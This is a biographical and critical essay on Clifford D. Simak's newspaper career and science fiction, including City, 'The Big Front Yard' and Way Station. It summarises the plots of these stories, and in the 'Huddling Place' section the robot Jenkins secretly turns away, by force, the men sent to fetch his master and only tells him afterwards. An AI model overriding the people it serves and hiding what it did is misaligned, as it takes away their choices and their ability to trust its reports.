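# Clifford D. Simak: newspaperman and science-fiction writer

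## Who was Clifford Simak, and what was his newspaper career?

Clifford Donald Simak (1904–1988) was an American newspaperman who for most of his life wrote science fiction in his spare time. Readers know him chiefly for *City* (1952) and *Way Station* (1963), and for a style that critics call pastoral. His stories contain little violence and place aliens and time machines among farmers and small-town people, usually in rural Wisconsin. In 1977 the Science Fiction Writers of America made him its third Grand Master, after Robert Heinlein and Jack Williamson. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Simak, Clifford D* ranks him, at his best, as "the finest pastoral elegist of his genre".

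Some terms from the magazine and award world come up throughout his career:

- Pulp magazine: a cheap fiction magazine of the early and middle twentieth century, and the place where most American science fiction first appeared.
- *Astounding*: the science-fiction magazine that John W. Campbell edited from 1937 until his death in 1971. It became *Analog* in 1960.
- *Galaxy*: a rival to *Astounding*, founded in 1950 under the editor H. L. Gold.
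- Fix-up: a book assembled from stories that first came out separately, often with new linking passages.
- Fanzine: an amateur magazine made by science-fiction readers.
- Worldcon: the annual World Science Fiction Convention.
- Hugo Award: the annual prize that Worldcon members vote for. A Retro Hugo goes to work from a year that had no Hugos.
- Nebula Award: the annual prize that members of the Science Fiction Writers of America (SFWA) vote for.
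- Grand Master: SFWA's honour for a lifetime's work.
- New Wave: the 1960s movement for more experimental and literary science fiction.

### From the farm to the first newspaper

Simak was born on the farm of his grandfather, Edward Wiseman, in the township of Millville in south-western Wisconsin. The hill farm stood on a promontory overlooking the place where the Wisconsin River runs into the Mississippi. His father, an immigrant from Bohemia, had come there as a hired hand, married Wiseman's daughter and cleared a farm of his own nearby.

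Most of the detail about these years comes from *Seekers of Tomorrow* (Moskowitz, 1967), a book of profiles that drew most of its biographical material from the writers themselves. Simak told Moskowitz that although he grew up in the 1900s and 1910s, he felt he had lived at the end of the pioneer days. He walked a mile and a half to a country school where one teacher taught all eight grades, then for four years rode a bad-tempered grey mare to the high school at Patch Grove, where he finished second in his class.

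He also told Moskowitz where his newspaper ambition came from. When he was about five, he saw his mother reading a paper and asked her whether it printed all the news from all over the world, and then whether it printed the truth. She said yes to both. He asked Moskowitz not to snicker, and said he knew from then on that he wanted to be a newspaperman.

Simak did not become a newspaperman until 1929, and the sources disagree about what he did before then. *Science Fiction Novelist Clifford Donald Simak, 83*, the Los Angeles Times obituary from April 1988, says he attended the University of Wisconsin and then taught school for several years. Moskowitz gives the reverse order. He writes that Simak took odd jobs after high school, did a two-year teacher-training course and taught for three years. Simak then tried to work his way through the university, failed, and took a newspaper job instead.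 Moskowitz's version is probably right, since it is more specific and Simak was evidently answering Moskowitz's questions.

It also shows that he almost certainly did not have a degree. Short biographies such as Minnesota Writers Map's *Clifford D. Simak* say that he studied journalism at Wisconsin, which is easy to misread as meaning that he graduated.

In the spring of 1929, Simak accepted a job on the *Iron River Reporter* in Iron River, Michigan. A few weeks later he married Agnes Kuchenberg, whom he had met at a cinema in Cassville, Wisconsin, where he was teaching.

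### Small papers, and a gap in the fiction

For the next ten years Simak moved from one small Midwestern paper to another. SNAC's *Simak, Clifford D., 1904-1988*, a biographical record that draws on library catalogues, lists him as a newspaper editor in Michigan, Iowa, North Dakota and Missouri during the 1930s. It doesn't name the papers, so the *Iron River Reporter* is the only one from this period that can be named with confidence.

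He began to sell fiction in the same years. He had been reading the pulp magazine *Amazing Stories* since 1927. Between December 1931 and November 1932 he published five science-fiction stories, four in Hugo Gernsback's *Wonder* magazines and one in *Astounding*. He published only one more between the end of 1932 and the middle of 1938. In that story, "The Creator" (1935), two men travel by time machine to the laboratory of the being that made our universe as an experiment, and help stop that being from destroying the universe.

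Simak said his newspaper work had kept him from writing science fiction. James Gunn, a science-fiction writer and scholar, filmed an interview with him at the 1971 Worldcon in Boston, which the review site Science Fiction and Other Suspect Ruminations has summarised. On the smaller newspapers, Simak said, "there's no such thing as an eight-hour day or a 40-hour week". He was able to return to science fiction only after he took a more stable post in Minneapolis.

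This is surely part of the truth, but the dates don't quite fit. Simak was already a small-town newspaperman when he sold the first five stories, so long hours had not stopped him in 1932. He returned to *Astounding* in July 1938, under its new editor, Campbell, with a second story that November, but he didn't join the Minneapolis papers until 1939. The steady job therefore can't very well explain why he returned, though it can explain why he kept going afterward.

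Money explains some of Simak's silence that his working hours do not. *Astounding* had paid two cents a word, on acceptance, which according to Moskowitz was four times what the other science-fiction magazines could afford. It suspended publication early in 1933, and the two remaining magazines, *Wonder Stories* and *Amazing Stories*, were skipping months and looked as if they might fold. Simak had sent *Amazing* his first story, "The Cubes of Ganymede", in early 1931. A fanzine listed it as accepted two years later, but the editor returned it in 1935 as "a bit dated". Simak wrote "The Creator" in this period with no buyer in view. He told Moskowitz that if there had been a market, he would have slanted his work towards it and never written that story. But the suspension of *Astounding* was temporary, so it is a poor explanation for his silence in 1936.

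The best evidence on the gap comes from Simak's private journals. David W. Wixon, his friend and literary executor, described them in reply to readers' questions under Black Gate's *David W. Wixon on Editing The Complete Short Fiction* (2015). They show that Simak submitted a Western to a magazine in 1933, followed by what seem from their titles to be mysteries, adventure stories and weird fantasies. Wixon could not assign one title, "So Riley's Fired Again!", to any genre. Simak also submitted an article to a journalism publication and at least two pieces to outdoor magazines, including "In the Wisconsin Bush", which went to *Field and Stream*. Most of these manuscripts are lost. Simak kept records only sporadically and did not always note what became of a submission, so nobody can say how many sold.

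So he seems to have stopped publishing science fiction for five years but kept writing. Wixon evidently thinks people have misunderstood this gap, since Author Wars' *David W. Wixon* lists a 2016 introduction called "The Misunderstood 'Hiatus'". The likeliest explanation is that Simak had little spare time, wrote what he could, sent it where he thought there might be money, and returned to science fiction when an editor he thought promising took over its best-paying magazine.

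### Minneapolis, 1939–1976

Simak spent the remaining thirty-seven years of his working life on the Minneapolis papers. The *Star* and the *Tribune* were separate titles for most of that time, but later biographers often treat them as one, which makes it harder to tell which paper he was on. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction places him at the *Star* from 1939 until he retired. The Los Angeles Times obituary describes him as a reporter, news editor and science editor for the *Star* and later for the *Tribune*.

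The obituary's version fits the rest of the evidence better. Simak became news editor of the *Star* in 1949, but the science series he ran from 1961 belonged to the *Tribune*. A *Tribune* editor remembered him at work in his seventies, and the *Tribune* interviewed him when he retired. The date of any formal transfer is uncertain, and he may have worked for both papers for a time.

A news editor on an American daily worked at a desk in the office. Reporters and wire services supplied far more copy than the paper could print, and the news editor decided what to run, at what length and how prominently, to meet a daily deadline. The post was a senior one, and it had an advantage for a writer over a small-town editorship because the work ended with the shift. A small-town editor might have to cover the council meeting, write it up and see the page to press.

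From 1961 Simak coordinated the *Tribune*'s Science Reading Series, which carried short articles for the general reader by scientists and popular-science writers. In 1965 he edited a book of selections from the 1962–63 season. Isaac Asimov, the biochemist and science-fiction writer, had more pieces in it than anyone else. He and Simak had been exchanging letters since Asimov was a young man. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews found some of the articles on research interesting enough but thought that such short pieces gained nothing from being collected, and complained that the book had no connecting theme or editorial prefaces. Much of this criticism applies to the short length of newspaper articles in general, but the missing prefaces were Simak's responsibility as editor.

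Simak also wrote popular science, and he is usually credited with four non-fiction books. In 1967 the Minnesota Academy of Science gave him an award for distinguished service to science. The award was unrelated to his fiction, and it suggests that by the 1960s he had a local reputation in science journalism that most of his science-fiction readers would not have known about.

He retired in 1976, aged 72, after forty-seven years in newspapers. Two interviewers from the fanzine *Lan's Lantern* later asked why he had waited so long. Science Fiction and Other Suspect Ruminations' *Exploration Log 9* (2025) summarizes his reply only vaguely, but his reasons involved Social Security and his small income from writing.

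### What the salary did for the fiction

If that summary is right, the newspaper was still paying most of Simak's bills in 1976, even though he had won two Hugos and published some twenty novels by then. The International Bibliography's *Clifford D. Simak* puts his lifetime total at 28 novels and more than 120 stories. Going by publication dates, all but eight of the novels had appeared by the year he retired.

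He did not think this unusual. In a 1953 talk to Minneapolis library staff, reprinted in *Exploration Log 16* (Science Fiction and Other Suspect Ruminations, 2026), he said that only a small percentage of science-fiction authors were "authors as such". The rest, he said, were engineers, scientists, medical technicians, advertising men, anthropologists and newspapermen who wrote because they felt a need to.

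The effect shows in his writing habits, which would have been hard for a writer living on two cents a word to keep up. When Truesdale and McGuire (1975) asked him in *Classic Clifford D. Simak Interview* how much time the newspaper left him, he said he had never figured it out. He tried to write something every day, but if nothing had come after fifteen or twenty minutes at the desk, he gave up for the day. He refused to set himself a number of pages because he said that kind of pressure would "make it a job instead of a creative process".

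Simak's newspaper salary meant that he could do without any particular sale, but he still cared what fiction paid. Around the time of the Second World War he began writing Westerns in earnest, which Wixon suspects paid a good deal better than science fiction. He seems to have sold fourteen, the last known one appearing in 1952. He also wrote five air-combat stories and then stopped, Wixon guesses because the formula bored him and the magazines paid very little. In 1976 he told the fanzine *Janus* that he had moved from short stories to novels partly because there was more money in novels.

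Robert Franklin, who was city editor of the *Tribune* for part of Simak's time there, told the Associated Press in 1988, "I was in awe of him." In the remarks, which the *Los Angeles Times* printed, Franklin described Simak as a world-class author who, even in his seventies, would work a full shift at the paper and then go home to write.

Simak's newspaper work kept him somewhat apart from other science-fiction writers and fans. When he came to Minneapolis, he helped start a local science-fiction club, which held its second meeting at his house. After the war, he helped for a while to revive it, along with the younger writer Poul Anderson. But he cut back on such activities as his newspaper duties grew, according to Science Fiction and Other Suspect Ruminations' *Exploration Log 15* (2026). He corresponded with Asimov and Jack Williamson long before he met either. In 1978 he told an interviewer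 that he had never been "in the science fiction swim", which he attributed to being a full-time newspaperman in the Midwest, far from the writers and editors of the East Coast.

### The surviving record

Simak's papers at the University of Minnesota run from 1939, the year he reached Minneapolis, to 1972, four years before he retired, so they leave out his small-town decade. SNAC lists related material in other writers' and editors' collections, including the papers of Frederik Pohl, a later editor of *Galaxy*, at Syracuse University. Open Road Media's *David W. Wixon* notes that Wixon read Simak's journals and rejected manuscripts while preparing a complete edition of the short fiction. Other people know of them largely through him.

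The basic reference work is Muriel Becker's *Clifford D. Simak: A Primary and Secondary Bibliography* (1980). Simak supplied the list of his writings outside science fiction, and Becker interviewed him in 1978 to clarify details about his family and publications. Robert Ewald's study of Simak's pastoral fiction appeared in 2006.

The interviews are seriously limited by how late they were given. *Science Fiction and Other Suspect Ruminations* identifies nine, all from 1971 or later, when Simak was at least 66. It also mentions a tenth, which George White conducted for the *Minneapolis Tribune* in August 1976 to mark Simak's retirement, but the compiler had not found a copy when the guide was published. Simak was therefore recalling the 1930s some forty years later, which may be why the Minneapolis job gets credit for a comeback that had started the year before. The quotations in Moskowitz,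 the 1953 talk and a 1941 fanzine article are earlier, but they contain little about life on a newspaper.

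## What did he write for John W. Campbell, and how did City come about?

Simak's first published story, "The World of the Red Sun", came out in *Wonder Stories* in December 1931. It is about time travel, which became a favourite device of his, but readers of *City* would recognise little else in his early stories. In "The Voice in the Void" (1932), someone desecrates a Martian tomb that may hold the relics of a Messiah from Earth. In "Hellhounds of the Cosmos" (also 1932), Earth's defenders merge into a single being to fight a monster in another dimension. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction rates these stories as less individual than his later work, which seems fair.

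"The Creator" (1935), the story of the universe-maker's laboratory, had the longest publishing history of them. It first appeared in the magazine *Marvel Tales* and was reissued as a booklet in 1946. A 1981 edition added appreciations by Asimov, Heinlein, Pohl and Williamson.

### Back to *Astounding*

As editor of *Astounding*, Campbell gathered a group of regular writers. Fans later called the period that followed, roughly the Second World War, the Golden Age of science fiction. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Campbell, John W, Jr*, no other magazine has dominated the genre in the same way. Simak had already published when he joined the group, unlike some of the writers Campbell discovered.

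His first story for Campbell, "Rule 18" (July 1938), has a light premise, an annual football game between Earth and Mars. The contents page of *Astounding* (1938) described a coach "who pulled the prize bright play of all Time", where the capital T hints at time travel. The characters are athletes and a coach. When James Gunn interviewed him in 1971, Simak was still proud that his stories for Campbell had put ordinary characters into strange situations.

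Isaac Asimov, then a young reader of the magazine, hated the first Simak story he read there, and Simak wrote to him about it. Britt Aamodt, who told the story on Minnesota public radio, credits the letter with changing both Asimov's opinion and the way he wrote. By April 1940 Asimov was an admirer, and in that month's *Astounding* he ranked Simak's *Cosmic Engineers* fourth among his ten favourite stories of 1939, behind stories by Jack Williamson, Robert Heinlein and E. E. Smith. Rubin (2011) reprints the list in *Another early Asimov letter in Astounding* and notes that Asimov later said he had modelled his clear style on Simak's.

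*Cosmic Engineers*, Simak's first full-length novel, ran from February to April 1939. In it, a group of humans, including a woman woken from suspended animation, help aliens prevent two universes from colliding. It is a galaxy-spanning adventure like those of E. E. Smith and Edmond Hamilton, and Asimov's list suggests that he liked such stories at twenty. The novel aged badly, and when Simak revised it for book publication in 1950, the critic Damon Knight called it a pot-boiler and complained that its people of the seventieth century talked like middle-class Americans of the 1930s.

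After publishing *Cosmic Engineers*, Campbell asked Simak to rewrite a novel that Campbell had written in about 1928, when he was eighteen. Simak changed it heavily, neither man much liked the result, and they put it aside. About a decade later H. L. Gold of *Galaxy* urgently wanted an unpublished novel, and Simak let him have this one. Campbell refused both joint credit and a share of the payment, so *Empire* (1951), a story of intrigue over a new source of power, came out under Simak's name alone, in a series that belonged to Campbell's chief rival. This account rests on what Simak told his bibliographer, Muriel Becker, in 1978. He had no obvious reason to invent it, since it doesn't make either man look especially good.

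### How the two men got on

Nearly all the evidence about Simak's working relationship with Campbell comes from Simak's own accounts after Campbell's death. The evidence for Campbell's side is mostly what he bought. He gave Simak a steady market for more than twenty years and printed seven of the eight stories that became *City*, although they were unlike the fiction his magazine was known for.

Simak told Becker that Campbell sent him single-spaced letters of seven or eight pages, meant to spur him into writing what Campbell wanted. Simak wanted "real people to tell the tales", such as football players, farmers homesteading on Venus and old soldiers. He eventually wrote back that he was weary of Campbell rejecting his stories "for the wrong reasons". He kept submitting stories, but he said there was some reserve between the two men from then on.

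A refusal to print stories about ordinary people can't explain the whole disagreement, because Campbell had bought one about football players in 1938. Simak said the coolness came "later on", without giving a date. In a 1978 interview for the fanzine *The Diversifier*, he said that Campbell had schooled his writers in what to produce and gradually became harder to interest in anything else as the 1940s went on. Science Fiction and Other Suspect Ruminations, which summarises both interviews, quotes Simak's description of *Galaxy* as "a breath of new life to me". He said nothing was out of bounds there, provided you did it well.

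He kept selling stories to Campbell, though. "Neighbor" (1954) and "The Big Front Yard" (1958) appeared in *Astounding*, and Campbell serialised a Simak novel in 1961. *Galaxy* seems to have been valuable to him mainly as a second market, where he could still sell a story that another editor had refused.

Simak also thought people gave Campbell too much credit for the Golden Age. He had a hunch that much the same improvement would have come without Campbell, "perhaps not as quickly nor so dramatically". The new magazines of around 1950 lend this some support, because they brought in fresh writers under other editors. But they appeared more than ten years after Campbell started, and by then he had shown that there were readers for better work. Simak's own career also counts a little against this view, since Campbell's arrival drew him back to science fiction.

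### The eight tales

*City* tells the history of the Webster family, their robot Jenkins and the end of human life on Earth, over many thousands of years. The stories in order are:

- "City" (May 1944). In the 1990s, family planes, cheap atomic power, factory-built houses and hydroponics (growing crops without soil) let almost everyone move to the country. John Webster works for the government of a dying city. He opposes the mayor's plan to burn its empty buildings, where ruined farmers are squatting, and loses his job.
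- "Huddling Place" (July 1944). In 2117 John's descendant Jerome can't bring himself to leave the family estate, even to save a friend's life. Jenkins, the butler, makes his first appearance.
- "Census" (September 1944). A census-taker meets a talking dog. Jerome's grandson Bruce has operated on dogs so that they can speak, and has made contact lenses so that they can read. The census-taker also finds Joe, a mutant who has started the ants on the road to civilisation.
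- "Desertion" (November 1944). Men on Jupiter have themselves converted into lopers, a native form of life, and none of them comes back from outside. Kent Fowler tries it with his old dog, Towser, and they find that Jupiter is a paradise to a loper.
- "Paradise" (June 1946). Five years later Fowler returns to tell everyone. Tyler Webster wants to suppress the news but could do so only by killing Fowler, and he won't. Most of the human race leaves for Jupiter.
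- "Hobbies" (November 1946). The last city, Geneva, holds a few people who are losing themselves in artificial dreams or long sleep. Outside, the Dogs are trying to make a world without killing. Jon Webster decides they will do better without human guidance, seals the city and puts himself to sleep.
- "Aesop" (December 1947). A young human outside Geneva reinvents the bow and arrow and kills a bird by accident. Jenkins concludes that people will never unlearn violence, and takes the remaining free humans to a parallel world.
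- "The Trouble with Ants" (January 1951), which became "The Simple Way" in the book. The ants' building is spreading across the Earth. Jenkins wakes Jon Webster to ask for advice, and Webster tells him to poison them. Jenkins can't accept killing on that scale, so the Dogs have to give up the Earth.

The details here mostly follow Brown (2019), in *Gone to the Dogs*, which goes through the book tale by tale. Other summaries differ. Coats (2019), in *City by Clifford D. Simak*, writes that Bruce Webster gives the dogs speech through genetic engineering, while Brown describes surgery whose effects somehow pass to the pups.

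The Los Angeles Times obituary makes a more serious mistake about the book when it describes a human race "eventually destroyed by the misuse of its own technological genius". Most people leave by choice because life on Jupiter is better, though one could say that comfortable machines had made them solitary and therefore readier to go. A few are asleep in Geneva, and the rest die out in the world where Jenkins left them.

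The eighth story appeared in *Fantastic Adventures*, so the common description of *City* as a set of *Astounding* stories is slightly wrong. Robert Ewald explains in his study of Simak, extracted on Simak Bibliography's *City* page, that Campbell did not like the idea of ants inheriting the Earth. Simak may have had this rejection in mind when he complained of rejections for the wrong reasons, though he doesn't seem to have said so. *Galaxy* had already serialised one of his novels by the time the eighth story appeared.

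When Gnome Press published *City* in May 1952, Simak added a preface and a scholarly note before each tale, all supposedly written by Dogs. By their time, the stories are ancient legends that families tell at the hearth. Black Gate's *A World Gone to the Dogs* opens with a passage in which the pups ask what Man is, what a city is and what a war is. The preface warns them not to take the tales too much to heart. Dog scholars called Bounce, Rover and Tige argue over where the legends came from, and the eccentric Tige thinks humans may really have existed. "Desertion" puzzles the scholars because it treats Jupiter as another world. They doubt that the last tale is genuine because it doesn't feel like the others.

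The notes hide the gaps between stories that Simak had not planned as a book, and they also contain good jokes about biblical scholarship. Brown prefers this frame to that of any other fix-up. P. Schuyler Miller, who reviewed the book for *Astounding* in 1953, ranked it among the year's best but thought the new material weaker than the stories. The frame changes how the stories read because it reveals on the first page that humanity will disappear, which magazine readers in 1944 did not know.

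### "Huddling Place"

In "Huddling Place", Simak's sympathy for country life is most clearly at odds with what he shows happening there. Buhlert (2020), in *Retro Review*, gives the fullest account of the magazine text and helps settle what Jenkins does at the end, which shorter summaries tend to soften.

The story opens with robots carrying the coffin at the funeral of Jerome Webster's father. The Websters have lived for generations on an estate with pines and a trout stream. Jerome once spent years on Mars as a doctor and wrote the standard work on Martian medicine, but now he never goes out. He has no need to, because equipment in the house lets him talk to anybody, visit any place, attend a concert or consult a library. His old friend Juwain, a Martian philosopher, visits him this way and asks why he has never gone back to Mars.

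Then Jerome sees his son off to Mars. When the ship has gone he panics, barely gets across the open concrete to the terminal, and sits huddled by a wall. Jenkins tells him that they can't leave yet because the helicopter needs repairs, and adds that Jerome's father had the same fear. It runs in the family and comes on at about fifty. To find out whether other people have it too, Jerome invites some 250 men to visit him, and three come.

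Then a call comes from Mars. Juwain, who can't be moved, needs a brain operation that only Jerome can perform. He is also close to finishing a philosophy that would carry both species forward by a hundred thousand years. Jerome says he cannot come, but the caller sends a ship anyway, and the president of the World Committee rings to insist. Jerome makes himself pack and has another attack while packing. Jenkins then comes in and tells him that some men had landed and wanted to take him to Mars. Jenkins thought the idea so preposterous that he hadn't liked to bother Jerome with it, and when the men wouldn't leave, he threw them out by force.

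Coats writes that Jenkins fails to notify Jerome of the ship, which is accurate but understated. Ewald, in the extract on Simak Bibliography's *Huddling Place* page, says Jerome finds the courage to go, only to learn that he is too late. That is probably too generous to Jerome. He had decided to go and had packed, but he was having a panic attack in his own house, with the landing field and the voyage still ahead of him. Simak leaves open whether he would have managed it.

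Buhlert finds Jenkins almost sinister on rereading and wonders whether he is deliberately making the family more dependent on him. A simpler explanation is that Jenkins has watched at least two Websters become unable to leave home and has learned to protect them from being asked to. His guess about his master is reasonable, though on this one day it might have been wrong.

By the end of the story, the "huddling place" of the title is the estate. Jerome sees, before he packs, that people who escaped from the cities have since chained themselves to their houses, and the story ends with his room feeling like a trap. The critic John Clute, in a comment that Unglue.it reproduces, instead takes the phrase as Simak's derisory term for cities, and Ewald reads it the same way.

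It isn't clear how much of this was Campbell's idea. He ran the story with a blurb presenting it as an important extrapolation of social trends. Buhlert notes that Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* (1956), with people on vast estates who never meet, closely resembles it, and suspects that both writers were answering one of Campbell's prompts. That's possible, but Asimov admired Simak and had learned from him, so he may simply have remembered the story. Simak may also have influenced Campbell, who wrote an editorial on cheap transport and the future of cities in February 1948, nearly four years after "City".

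### Was it a book about the war?

In 1971 Simak told Gunn that *City* came out of the Second World War. He had been "terribly disillusioned" by what the human race was doing to itself, and by the fact that nations could still use war as policy. News of Dachau and the other concentration camps made him imagine a world he would want to live in. He called the book a plea for honesty, kindness and brotherhood.

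The dates make this hard to accept for the whole book. *Astounding* printed four of the eight stories between May and November 1944, and Simak must have written them some months earlier. American troops did not reach Dachau until April 1945, and most Americans first saw what was in the camps that spring. His account is still possible, since Dachau had been in the news since 1933 and a newspaperman could have known a good deal before 1945, but the first stories don't read like a response to Dachau.

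In the 1952 book version of "City", fear of atomic war helps to empty the cities. An old man remarks that it is hard to fight a war with nothing to aim at, and John Webster reminds the council of nights in the 1950s and 60s spent listening for the bomb. *Science Fiction and Other Suspect Ruminations* compared the book with the magazine text and found that Simak had added both passages for the book. In the 1944 version, people left the cities because they had cheap land and family planes. The anger in that version is about farmers whom the hydroponics companies have put out of business. The reviewer connects it with the farmer and labour politics of Minnesota, which is a much better fit than Dachau.

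"Huddling Place" is about fear and comfort. The same comparison, though less thorough for this story, showed no major additions to it. "Census" gives another species its chance, but it isn't about human cruelty. Of the 1944 stories, only "Desertion" fits Simak's account at all well, because Fowler finds it much better not to be a man and doesn't want to change back.

The account fits the later stories easily. Tyler Webster lets his species go rather than commit one murder. The Dogs try to abolish killing, but an arrow brings it back, and Jenkins gives up the Earth because the human remedy is to use poison. Simak published all these stories in 1946 or later. He was probably describing honestly what the series had come to mean to him by the time he finished it, and assuming, twenty-seven years after the first story, that he had meant it from the start.

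### Afterwards

*City* won the International Fantasy Award for 1953 over competitors including Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano*. Black Gate's *Stories the Dogs Tell* describes the prize as one of the very earliest for science fiction or fantasy.

Simak considered the series finished. After Campbell died, the writer and editor Harry Harrison planned a memorial anthology as a last issue of the old *Astounding*, and asked Simak for one more *City* story. Simak was reluctant, but he told Truesdale and McGuire in 1975 that he agreed because Harrison was the one asking, because it was for Campbell, and because he was flattered. In "Epilog" (1973), Jenkins is alone on Earth at the old Webster house, surrounded by the ants' city. The ants turn out to be dead. Inside their walls he finds one sculpture repeated endlessly, of a human boot kicking over an anthill, as Joe once did to theirs. Robots who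 left long ago then come back and offer him work on other planets. Simak thought the story could have been better. Ace added it to *City* in 1981.

To write it he reread *City* for the first time in fifteen years or more. He found the writing "somewhat crude, and juvenile" and "absolutely ached" to rewrite the book. He left it alone because he thought a rewrite would be better made but would lose the book's spirit entirely, since he no longer thought the way he had when he wrote it.

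The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction praises Jenkins as an excellent portrait of a robot but finds his behaviour in the early stories "uncomfortably Stepin-Fetchit-like". Stepin Fetchit was the stage name of a Black film actor famous in the 1920s and 30s for playing a slow, servile caricature. The comparison is a bit loose, since Jenkins is never lazy and is usually more capable than the man he serves, but the discomfort is justified. In 1944 he is a devoted servant who calls his owner "sir" and seems to want nothing for himself, and the story doesn't address whether he should be free to leave. Later Jenkins decides where the last humans will live, and he doesn't tell the Dogs Jon Webster's advice about poison. He is still looking after the Websters' house when the robots' ship arrives in "Epilog".

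## What did he write after 1950, and which honours did he receive?

Simak's first serial for *Galaxy*, "Time Quarry", began in the magazine's first issue in October 1950 and came out as a book, *Time and Again*, in 1951 with a different ending. It is about Asher Sutton, a spaceman who comes home twenty years after everyone gave him up for lost. He is going to write a book about what he learned on a distant planet, and people from the future are already fighting a war over its contents. One side wants it to promise a destiny to human beings alone. The androids, artificial people whom humans treat as property, want it to include every living thing, as Sutton intends. Simak told James Gunn in 1971 that this was one of his earliest attempts to say something substantial in a story. The novel was very popular, though *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* considers its tricky plot an early sign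 of what went wrong with some of his books in the late 1970s.

In his second *Galaxy* serial, *Ring Around the Sun* (1953), a secret society of mutants sells razor blades that never go blunt and cars that never wear out. They mean to wreck the industrial economy and give the people ruined by its collapse a new start on a chain of empty parallel Earths. Simak clearly prefers farms to cities here, but he didn't idealise all country people, and some in the book are intolerant.

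He then published no new novel until 1961. He spent the rest of the 1950s writing dozens of short stories, and filled three large collections between 1956 and 1962. In "A Death in the House" (1959), for example, a lonely old farmer finds a dying alien that looks like a plant. He takes it indoors, buries it decently when it dies, and later gives up his hoard of silver dollars to mend its ship.

### "The Big Front Yard"

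"The Big Front Yard" (1958) won Simak his first Hugo. In this novelette, Hiram Taine mends appliances and deals in antiques in a small town. Something he can't see starts improving his house. It puts up a ceiling that he can't scratch, and a black-and-white television set that he has taken in for repair begins to show colour. Then the front of the house opens onto a desert on another planet, while the back door still leads to the town.

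The government and a local businessman both take a close interest, while Taine mostly wants to keep his property. When traders arrive from further worlds, only Beasly, a neighbour whom the town takes for a simpleton, can talk to them. The traders exchange ideas rather than goods, and Taine, who has haggled over old furniture all his life, learns that they have never thought of paint.

tbritz13 (2018), in *The Big Front Yard*, a short reader's review, describes Simak's universe as "both infinite and just outside of your front door", and that is probably much of what the voters liked. Simak had a reason for choosing such heroes. He told an interviewer for *Amazing Stories* in 1980 that he doubted an alien visitor would seek out a professional, and that an ordinary man was more likely than a scientist to take the alien on its own terms.

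The award came at the Detroit Worldcon on 7 September 1959. According to Fancyclopedia's *1959 Best Novelette Hugo*, this was the first year members made nominations and then voted on a final ballot. The other finalists included stories by Fritz Leiber, Zenna Henderson and C. M. Kornbluth.

### Why he turned to novels

Simak published twenty-one novels between 1961 and 1982, and for most of that time he still had a full-time job. He wrote novels partly for the money, but he also told *Janus* in 1976 that there was "more satisfaction in writing novels" and that he could perhaps write one more easily than a short story.

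That last reason fits the way he worked. He told Truesdale and McGuire that he plotted the first half of a story fairly tightly and the second half only loosely. By the middle, the characters had usually turned it into a different story, so he replotted the rest, sometimes twice. A short story leaves little room for replotting. The habit may also explain why some of his later novels wander.

### *Way Station* and pastoral science fiction

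*Way Station* (1963), which *Galaxy* serialised as "Here Gather the Stars", is the best example of what critics call pastoral science fiction, which is set in the countryside or based on rural values. Enoch Wallace fought for the Union in the Civil War and went home to his parents' farm in south-western Wisconsin. After they died, an alien whom he calls Ulysses asked to use the house as a relay station for travellers crossing the galaxy by matter transmission. Enoch doesn't age while he is inside the house, so by the 1960s he is over 120 but looks about thirty.

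He records the travellers in his journals, keeps the presents they give him, and drinks coffee with Ulysses. Once a day he walks out with his rifle to meet the mailman. The neighbours have noticed that he doesn't age, but they are country people and leave him alone.

The trouble begins when an intelligence agent from Washington investigates Enoch, the man who won't die, and his people dig up and take the body of an alien that Enoch had buried in the family plot. The theft offends the dead alien's people and gives a galactic faction an excuse to close the station. Meanwhile, Enoch has used a statistical method he learned from another species to work out that Earth is heading for nuclear war. Ulysses tells him this could be remedied by making the whole human race too stupid to use its machines for several generations, and Enoch has to consider whether to ask for it. He is rescued when a stolen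 relic, which lets the peoples of the galaxy feel a spiritual force they all believe in, turns up near the station and Lucy Fisher, the deaf and mute daughter of a hostile neighbour, proves able to use it.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that some superior civilisation nearly always supports Simak's rural paradises. In this one, Enoch can live like a nineteenth-century farmer because alien engineers have made his house indestructible and him ageless. The pastoral element is therefore compatible with advanced technology and has more to do with how people behave. Enoch treats a visitor from another star much as a decent farmer would treat a stranger at the door.

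It isn't quite a portrait of Wisconsin, either. Simak told the interviewer Paul Walker in 1972 that he didn't consider himself a regionalist. He had found a peace in the country of his childhood that he found nowhere else, but when he went back he felt "faintly disappointed and slightly alien", because the place no longer matched the picture in his mind. The Encyclopedia calls his nostalgia that of an exile, since he spent most of his adult life in a large city almost 200 miles away.

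The Encyclopedia considers *Way Station* probably his best novel, for its warmth and its imaginative detail. The Hugo voters of 1964 were less united. Fancyclopedia's *1964 Best Novel Hugo* gives the count:

| Novel | Author | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| *Way Station* | Clifford D. Simak | 63 |
| *Glory Road* | Robert A. Heinlein | 54 |
| *Witch World* | Andre Norton | 54 |
| *Dune World* | Frank Herbert | 51 |
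| *Cat's Cradle* | Kurt Vonnegut | 30 |

*Way Station* won the 1964 Hugo with 24 per cent of the vote, according to File 770, a fan news site. The rules of the time gave the prize to the nominee with the most votes, even without a majority, as The Hugo Awards' *1964 Hugo Awards* explains. Worldcon later introduced ranked ballots, and nobody can say whether *Way Station* would have won under that system. *Dune World*, the serial that became the first part of *Dune*, finished twelve votes behind.

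### Goblins, and the case against the late novels

In *All Flesh Is Grass* (1965), an intelligence made up of purple flowers seals off the town of Millville. The Encyclopedia describes this book and the two novels of 1967 as enjoyable but "essentially repetitive". Simak then seemed to change direction. In *The Goblin Reservation* (1968), a professor returns from a trip between planets and learns that he died the week before. His friends include a Neanderthal named Alley Oop and a ghost who can't remember whose ghost he is, and goblins and trolls live on a reservation nearby.

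Simak told Truesdale and McGuire that this book had been the most fun to write. Alley Oop "took over", he said, and became the chief character. He had already told Walker that he saw little difference between the new mythology of robots and aliens and the old one of goblins and ghosts, so he saw no reason to keep them apart. According to the Encyclopedia, the book only looked new and was really another Wisconsin-valley story, told whimsically.

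It is severe about what followed, saying that whimsy was winning by the early 1970s. It names seven novels, from *Destiny Doll* (1971) to *Highway of Eternity* (1986), that it says have only flashes of the old talent among "a good deal of sheer silliness". It attributes this to depression, war and progress, which had changed the country Simak really cared about, so that any return to rural simplicity was bound to seem feeble. That's plausible, although the country had changed just as much by 1963, when he wrote *Way Station*. The charge of repetition is easier to support. *Mastodonia* (1978), for instance, is a much longer version of a story he had sold to *Galaxy* in 1955.

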